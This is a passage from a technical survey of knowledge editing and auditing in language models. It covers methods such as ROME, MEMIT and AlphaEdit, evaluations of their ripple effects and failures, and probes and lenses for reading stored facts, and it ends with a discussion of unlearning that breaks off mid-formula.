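Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many ordinary keys share, so the edit depends mostly on what is unusual about the key for "Beats Music".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

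### Thousands of facts at once

ROME forces the matrix to return $v$ exactly. This works for one fact, but thousands of facts have to share the same weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which minimizes the total error across all the new facts and the old keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, where ROME uses an exact constraint and MEMIT uses a least-squares fit.

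MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it first finds the vector that the last subject token should have after layer 8. It then edits the MLP in layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed, the one in layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits using questions from the zsRE dataset, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 27% with MEMIT and fell to 0.9% with ROME.

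Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect other keys more strictly. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and allow changes only in directions that these keys hardly use. In the two-dimensional example, suppose $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the key to protect. The update must then ignore that direction. Leaving out a term that keeps updates small, the result is

$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

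This matrix still sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and it returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ unchanged. But it changes the outputs for keys outside the protected set. The output for $(0, 1)$, which the ROME edit didn't change, now shifts by $(0.75, -0.75)$.

AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The score for similar subjects was 67.9%, above MEMIT's 51.6% but below the unedited model's 89.5%. The need for this protection depends on the model, since MEMIT reached 98.6% on the edited prompts on GPT-J.

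### Using edits to confirm a location

Researchers have used successful edits as evidence that a model stores a fact in a particular layer, reasoning that edits work best where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to the region that causal tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

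This argument depends on edits to a fact working best at the layer where the model stores it. Edits at other layers must also fail or do clearly worse, since otherwise success at one layer wouldn't show that the fact is stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the first premise fact by fact, using causal tracing as the measure of where a fact is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applied ROME at nine of its 28 layers. Their main score is the increase in the probability $p$ of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

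$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits within the usual range still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

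The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Edits at the last layer were bound to fail because no later attention layer could carry the change from the subject's position to the answer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrases, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset, so a ceiling on the scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

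They also tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Many researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, including Kwon and colleagues in 2026. Benz and colleagues doubt that tracing can identify a single layer to edit, because its result changes with the wording of the prompt. Testing the candidate layers directly is safer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also compared eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also chose where to edit by measuring the edits.

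### Edits at random locations

The second premise, that edits elsewhere should do worse, is also poorly supported. Wang and Veitch examined a case in which the evidence from editing had looked strong. An earlier method made Alpaca-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, selected because probes on them best separated true answers from false ones. When the shift was computed as in the earlier method, editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones.

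Wang and Veitch suspected that the method had found poor edits for the random heads. They therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. These edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model at the selected heads, and often did just as well at random heads. They then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these heads matched full fine-tuning on their own, though none of the five had scored highly with the probes.

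This experiment concerned truthfulness, a general tendency that many components may be able to influence. Changing a single fact, such as who owns Beats Music, without changing anything else is a narrower task. Still, the same objection applies to facts, because ROME also worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried.

Defenders of localization can reply that an edit can work at any stage that recall depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. In the standard account, the attributes of Beats Music accumulate in the vector at "Music" until attention heads in the upper layers read them. Any layer before that point can override what the others have contributed by adding a large enough vector there. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do.

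The reply explains why ROME's success depends more on which token is edited than on which layer. Edits at other tokens generalized badly, which still supports the idea that recall passes through the last subject token. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the original may survive in the weights and affect answers to questions that reach it by another route.

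### Ripple effects

Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, while its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used Wikidata to build a test of such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The test covers recently added facts, random facts and facts about popular entities. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model had answered correctly about the relevant facts before the edit.

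The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. The examples are for an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's own sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new attribute | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% |
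| The edited fact, reached through another entity | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% |

Edits carried over well to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Averaged over the six kinds of test, accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. Larger models generally did better. Logical consequences were harder to get right for popular entities, since more facts follow from a change to them. On this test in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones.

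Cohen and colleagues got the best results by leaving the model unedited and putting the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". With this method, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat its ROME-edited version by 29 points on average. The model could often infer the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, but not when it was written into the weights.

They also sorted 200 failures for each of several models. When LLaMA was edited with ROME, only 20.5% of its failures were the original answer. Another 45% were non-answers such as "a mystery", and the remaining 34.5% were wrong or unrelated answers. In these failures, the old fact sometimes survives, but more often the edit damages the model's stored knowledge.

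### Why one edit changes other facts about the subject

After ROME edited GPT-2 XL's stored fact about Prince's siblings, the model usually got his mother wrong, although the edit had nothing to do with her. The likely reason is that the key ROME uses to trigger the edit isn't specific to siblings. In a prompt such as "Prince's mother is", the relation comes after the name, so the causal mask makes the vector at "Prince" the same for every relation. The key can differ when the relation comes first, but ROME averages over random openings and so doesn't tie the key to any one relation. Every question about Prince therefore tends to trigger the edit. Only the value can limit the change to siblings, and ROME's objective does little to make it do so beyond preserving the model's predictions after "Prince is a".

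In one example from *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an edit moved the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the model then also answered "Los Angeles" to unrelated questions about the Games. The paper's own method, FiNE, chooses individual MLP neurons by how strongly they promote the old answer at the *last* position of the prompt. By then the model has read the relation, so the choice of neurons can depend on it.

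In GPT-J, edits with FiNE, MEMIT and ROME each produced the new answer more than 99% of the time. On a test consisting almost entirely of questions about other relations of the same subject, 84.2% of answers stayed the same with FiNE, compared with 53.2% with MEMIT and 37.4% with ROME. But FiNE's better targeting helped little on questions about the logical consequences of an edit, where it scored 17.5% and ROME scored 16.1%. The model edited with FiNE also repeated itself more.

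Edits can also spread to other subjects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal vectors. In the two-dimensional example, too, any key that overlaps with the edited key receives part of the edit.

### Routes an edit does not reach

Even a well-targeted edit can miss some of the ways a model retrieves a fact. Hochman and colleagues found second paths in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which suggest that other layers may hold copies of the fact. Those layers would keep writing "Apple" into the vector at "Music" after an edit changes the answer to "Sony". The optimized value is strong enough to outweigh them on the prompts used for editing, but a differently worded question may draw more on the copies.

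Attention heads can also supply attributes. Geva and colleagues found heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 whose weights map part of a name directly to an attribute. Editing an MLP doesn't change those weights, so a head that maps "Beats" to "Apple" can still do so after the edit, and its output can offset the effect of the edited vector at the last position.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so it takes separate edits to change what a model says the Space Needle is known for and what it names as Seattle's landmark. Each edit is tied to a key from the last token of the subject, here "Space Needle". When a prompt starts from the attribute, as in "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", that name doesn't appear before the answer, so the edit isn't triggered.

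Two-step questions have the same problem. A question about "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't name Prince, so the model has to identify him first. Experiments on unedited models suggest that this often happens in layers above the ones that ROME and MEMIT edit. If so, the vector for Prince forms too late to act as a key in those layers. Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids this, because the text about Prince passes through every layer and attention can reach it from any later position.

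None of these explanations comes from an experiment that traced a failed edit to a particular route. Researchers could test them by knocking out the suspected copies or heads on questions where an edited model returns to the old answer. If the model then gave the new answer, that would show that those copies or heads had caused the failure.

### Realistic questions

High success rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. Six editing methods corrected Llama 2 7B's wrong answers 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier evaluations had typically reported success rates of about 96%.

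Two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, store new facts in added components and did especially badly, lowering the average. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, so the decline for methods that rewrite MLPs is serious but smaller than the average decline.

Most of the decline came from the scoring procedure rather than the questions. The usual procedure tests the model on the same prompt used for the edit. It feeds the model the correct preceding tokens as it answers (teacher forcing), so one mistake can't lead to another. It then cuts the output off at the length of the right answer and gives credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues instead added ordinary task instructions, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result.

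Tests that cut off an edited model's output at the length of the correct answer can miss errors that come after it. With task instructions in the prompt, Llama 3 8B edited with ROME was right 78.3% of the time with this cutoff, but 55.6% of the time when it generated text until it stopped on its own. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. This fits how ROME works, because the altered vector remains in the context after the model has answered, and attention heads can keep extracting the same attribute from it.

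### Sequences of edits

Facts change continually, so a practical editing method has to keep working after many edits to the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time. The model's recall of other facts got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. With MEMIT, the model lost just over a third as many of the earlier edits as it did with ROME.

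Yang and colleagues found much worse results when they combined 1,000 successive edits with realistic scoring. The table gives their figures for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how well the model preserved its answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | After 1,000 edits, realistic scoring | Unrelated answers after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
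| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Fine-tuning kept the most edits but destroyed nearly everything else. GRACE preserved unrelated answers but hardly changed the ones it was meant to edit. Making all 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch helped, but results stayed below 30% in every batch setting.

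AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed for long sequences of edits, wasn't among the six methods. It protects earlier edits, which seems to prevent the worst of the collapse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added the same protection to eight other methods and made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. With the protected version of MEMIT, the model produced the exact new answer for 98.2% of the edited CounterFact prompts. These are short answers to the prompts used for editing, so the result doesn't show how the model would do under realistic scoring.

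### Negated questions

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether edited models take account of the whole sentence. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it still continued with "English". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to plain and negated prompts.

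| Dataset | MEMIT, plain | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, plain | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Models edited with negated sentences and tested with plain ones also produced the target word most of the time on the first three datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing methods exploit shortcuts, much like adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to force a chosen output. In their view, the edit connects "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words in between.

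The claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, since the edited models handled most negated prompts correctly on Wiki-CounterFact. The main results also lack a baseline for the unedited model. Before the edit, "English" is a sensible way to complete the negated sentence, because Darrieux's native language isn't English. Some of the apparent failures could therefore have existed before the edit.

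The causal mask also makes the vector at "Darrieux" the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so no edit at that position can take the negation into account. Later layers have to do that, as they do for facts the model learned in training. A fair test would measure how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French". If it does so as often as the edited model gives the edited answer, the problem is how the model handles negation rather than the edit.

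A second test, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking edited models whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would score 50%. The correct verdict was always "true", so the model usually rejected the new fact even though it would state it when prompted. The old fact may still influence the verdict through a route the edit missed, but a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the scores.

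### Layer-specific edits for rules

Some newer work tries to use findings about where models store knowledge to make better edits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, edit rules from mathematics and physics instead of facts about entities. Each of their 200 rules has a formula, a description in words and a worked example. One edit changes the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The description must then mention a sum, and the worked example for 16 and 9 must give 5.

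In causal tracing on GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and worked examples in layers 13 to 15. The paper's method, DMLE, builds on MEMIT. It makes one shared change in the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and a separate change in the middle layers for examples. In the evaluation, the models wrote free-form answers and another language model scored them.

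In Qwen2-7B, consistency across the three forms rose from 19.6% with MEMIT to 87.6% with DMLE, and correct use of the new rule in numerical examples rose from 39.9% to 64.6%. Most of the consistency gain came from giving the model all three versions of the rule. The MEMIT baseline edited each form on its own, and when Wang and colleagues edited all three in the usual, fixed range of layers, consistency was already 82.5%. The result is therefore weaker evidence that localization informs editing than the full gain suggests.

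Location seems to have mattered more for the numerical examples. Editing all three forms in the fixed layers gave 50.6%, and moving to the layers suggested by tracing added the other 14 points. The team would also need to test other pairs of early and middle ranges to show that tracing had found the right layers, because Hase and colleagues' results make it unsafe to assume that the traced layers are best. The method's performance also depends on the model. In Llama 3 8B, DMLE reached only 45.9% for consistency, and even the edited statements themselves were correct only 54.2% of the time.

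## Auditing what a model knows

Asking a model questions doesn't always show which facts it encodes. It can guess a right answer, and it can fail to output a fact that its weights encode, sometimes because developers have tried to delete that fact. Researchers have therefore tried to inspect the model's internals. Where they should look depends on what they want to find out.

| Audit question | Example | Step to inspect |
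|---|---|---|
| Does the model hold this fact? | Does it know that Apple owns Beats Music? | Extraction: the vectors from which the model produces or judges an answer |
| Does it know this entity well enough to be trusted? | How many questions about Beats Music would it get right? | Enrichment: the vector at "Music", the last subject token |
| Is a deleted fact really gone? | Can the model still supply the owner after an attempt to delete it? | The source of enrichment: the weights that add attributes to that vector |

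### Estimating knowledge of an entity

If a model gathers an entity's attributes at the last subject token, the vector there should indicate how much the model knows before it answers anything. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this with a probe called KEEN. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the vectors at the last subject token from three neighboring layers, about three-quarters of the way up the network, rescaled them and averaged them into one vector $z$. The probe is

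$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of trained weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe learns to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. For George Washington, that share was 0.67 in Pythia 12B, over 12 questions.

The experiment used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested KEEN on entities that were not in its training data. Across six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, KEEN's scores correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. In a second test, two models wrote short biographies, and KEEN predicted what share of the claims Wikipedia supported, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77. A probe trained only on the questions also predicted the biographies' accuracy, with a correlation of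 about 0.6, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of one set of questions.

Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few very famous entities dominate the numbers. When Gottesman and Geva put popularity on a logarithmic scale, its correlation for one model's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in the other tests.

Whether KEEN is accurate enough to trust depends on the use. Its scores have a correlation of 0.68 with the model's accuracy, which leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. KEEN also tends to score entities too high when the model knows little about them, and those are the cases where a warning matters most. It also can't identify which facts are missing. For example, it might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't show whether the model knows which military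 academy he attended. KEEN therefore suits decisions about whole entities, such as when a system should look up a document instead of relying on the model's memory. It gives a graded estimate, whereas the known-entity features in Gemma 2 mainly separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy on an entity without lowering the KEEN score computed from that entity's vector. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on paragraphs about one entity at a time. Accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other entities, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

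To see which measure was right, the researchers took the vectors at the entity's name from an intermediate layer and patched them into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later processing. Accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. The fine-tuned model still encoded the facts, but its later layers kept them from reaching the output. The team chose these 85 entities because their scores had stayed stable, so the result shows that facts can survive fine-tuning inside the model but doesn't establish how often this happens.

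### Right answers that a model does not give

KEEN estimates knowledge of an entity as a whole. To study single facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers,

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

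External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal scores also use its vectors. If the best internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one, the model has what the team calls hidden knowledge.

One question for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table gives three scores for each candidate answer: the probability that the model generates it, the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the output of a linear probe.

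| Answer | Correct? | Generation | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation orders three of these pairs correctly ($K = 0.375$), the "True" test five ($K = 0.625$) and the probe all eight ($K = 1$). However, the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six answers if used as a yes-or-no test. The evidence of knowledge comes from how the probe ranks the answers, so an auditor needs a good list of candidates to rank.

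The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model judge them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, and the gap was 57% in Gemma 2 and 14% in Llama 3.

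For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Choosing the most likely token at each step gave 21.2% accuracy, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%. Adding the correct answers missing from the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

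These cases may be closer to recognition than to recall, because the model reads the right answer before the probe does, and the answer's text can supply a clue, as "Volvo" does here. The size of the gap also depends on which external scores the team tried. The "True" test was always the best of the three, and it is much of the reason the gap in Llama is small. A better way of asking might narrow the gap further. Still, an auditor who looked only at these models' generated answers would underestimate what they know.

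### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labeled examples, so it finds only what the auditor thought to look for. The logit lens doesn't need them, but it is unreliable in earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to try to correct this.

The researchers, at Anthropic, started by measuring how a slight change to the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ affects the final vector at the same position or a later one, $j$. They averaged these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

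$$J_\ell = \text{mean}_{\,\text{prompts},\; i,\; j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, the lens reads a vector as

$$\text{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, x^{\ell})\right)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

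The average includes later positions, so a word can rank highly even if the model would not say it next. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word after "Music" is "is", but "Apple" could still appear in the reading at "Music". Averaging over unrelated prompts also removes most of what is specific to one context, leaving the words that a vector generally makes the model more likely to say. An LRE instead averages Jacobians over examples of a single relation.

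The lens has limits that matter for an audit. In roughly the first third of the layers in the Claude models tested, its readings were mostly noise. If these models enrich entities as early as Llama 3.1 does, the lens can't show the attributes being added. It also lists only single tokens, so it has no entry for a name like "Pietro Mennea". And the directions it reads account for a small part of what a vector contains. In the vectors the team built for individual concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, those directions typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance.

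The small, readable part of a concept's vector had a large influence on what the model reported. The team asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the readable part of one concept's vector with another's, the new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

### Used by one route, reported by another

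The most useful result for auditing concerns information that a model needs for two kinds of task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. They then swapped the lens directions for two languages, such as "Spanish" and "French", and left the rest of each vector unchanged.

The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. The word "Spanish" was readable at similar rates in all these tasks, but only the answers about the language and the author depended on it.

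In a second experiment, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right length, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the passage. Numbers appeared only when the model was asked how long the lines were, and changing them then changed the answer, for example from 46 to 65. An auditor who read the vectors during the first task would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about line length.

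These tests covered eight and eleven passages, and they examined the language or width of a text, which are not facts about an entity. The team did obtain some evidence on facts about entities. Swapping the concept "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent in answer to different questions. Swaps of normal strength produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly readable.

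Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position left scores close to normal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell below those of a smaller Claude model. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar gap between judging an answer and generating it, though MMLU and TriviaQA differ in more than their format.

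### Tests by outsiders

The explainer *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while with the logit lens "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but it illustrates the method's expected advantage of revealing an intermediate idea earlier. The explainer also warns that the lens can miss anything a model represents in a form not ready to be put into words. A reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment found the evidence for readable intermediate steps convincing, but expected the lens to produce false positives as well as omissions.

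An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. It was also better at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is more damaging because the Jacobian lens takes later positions into account. The replication averaged over at most 150 texts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, though going from 30 to 150 made little difference.

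A result on models this small shows that the Jacobian lens does not always outperform the logit lens, but it reveals little about large models. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves the Jacobian lens less to correct, and a 12-layer network has less room for the unspoken intermediate steps that the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal. Predicting upcoming tokens is also a different task from finding those steps. Auditors should test a lens on facts that a model demonstrably knows before using it on that model.

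### Traces in the weights after unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge, for instance because it is private or dangerous. Methods for this are called unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger point out that it has been unclear whether these methods remove information from the weights or only make it harder to access.

In the key-value reading, each MLP neuron adds a fixed value vector to the residual stream. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for value vectors whose top tokens all concerned one concept. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B, these tokens included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". The researchers kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about that concept but not about others. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo 7B.

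They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked how much the vectors had changed. The table shows results for Llama 2. Overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The other two columns measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of its original answers, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
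|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (gradient difference) | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Fine-tuning (preference training) | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT, with a meaningless new answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Damaging the concept's vector directly | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning drastically changed the answers but left the vectors almost unchanged, and it only partly reduced the model's use of them. On questions about ten of the concepts, the vectors' average activation fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after preference training. Facts that a model has supposedly unlearned can often be recovered, and Hong and colleagues found that recovery was harder when the vectors themselves had changed.

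The method in the last row has an unfair advantage because it targeted the same vectors that the benchmark measures. Even with the vector destroyed, the model's answers partly matched the originals, so other weights must have supplied some of the information. Hong and colleagues selected concepts that have a clear vector and searched only the MLPs. An intact vector is therefore good evidence that some knowledge remains, but the benchmark can't show that all of it is gone.

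### Unlearning at the lookup stage

If fine-tuning to remove a fact mostly leaves it in the weights, training only the layers that supply the fact might work better. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tried this in Gemma 7B with the athletes from *Fact Finding*. They trained only the MLPs between layers 2 and 7, because probes for an athlete's sport improved most there. For comparison, they trained a similar number of parameters in components chosen by their effect on the output, using either causal tracing or attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching.

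In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model associate 16 athletes with golf instead of their true sports. In another, they tried to make it forget the sport of every basketball player. They then tested the model with the original kind of prompt and with multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often it still gave the true sport.

| Trained components | 16 athletes, original prompt | 16 athletes, multiple choice | Basketball players, multiple choice |
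|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs that look up the sport | 0.1% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 58.6% | 94.5% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching | 44.7% | 89.5% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.1% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 35.4% | 15.5% | 19.6% |

Choosing which components to edit by their effect on the output worked badly. When attribution patching was used to choose them, the model never gave a basketball player's true sport on the original prompt, but it still chose the right multiple-choice option 76.7% of the time. The edit had probably changed how the model expresses the sport without stopping the sport from reaching the athlete's vector. After the lookup MLPs were trained, probes also recovered less about the 16 athletes from the vectors, and the facts were harder to restore.

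With four options, a model that had lost the fact would be right about 25% of the time, so the score of 11% on basketball suggests that the model was avoiding the answer "basketball". Training it to forget only basketball players would encourage that. The experiment with 16 athletes from three sports is less open to this objection, but its low scores partly reflect the new answer, golf.

The result was more modest for Gemma 2 9B on 16 CounterFact statements. The edited model still chose the true answer 29.5% of the time when Guo and colleagues trained the lookup MLPs, 39.0% when they trained all MLPs and 48.1% with causal tracing. So part of the benefit comes from training MLPs in general. They also found attention heads in Gemma 7B that affect the sport in the athlete's vector, but they didn't edit those heads.

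A later paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), confines unwanted knowledge to a location chosen in advance during pretraining, so that developers can remove it afterwards. Restoring the knowledge then took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, a standard unlearning method that relies on fine-tuning. This supports the idea that location matters for removal, but the method requires developers to decide before training begins what they will remove.

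### Why a failed readout proves little

A successful readout with good controls is evidence that a model holds a fact. A failed one is much weaker evidence that it does not. How much weaker depends on how often the readout detects facts that the model does hold. Call this detection rate $s$, and let $f$ be the rate of false alarms for facts that the model does not hold. If $p$ is the probability that the model holds the fact before anyone looks, then after a failed readout the probability is

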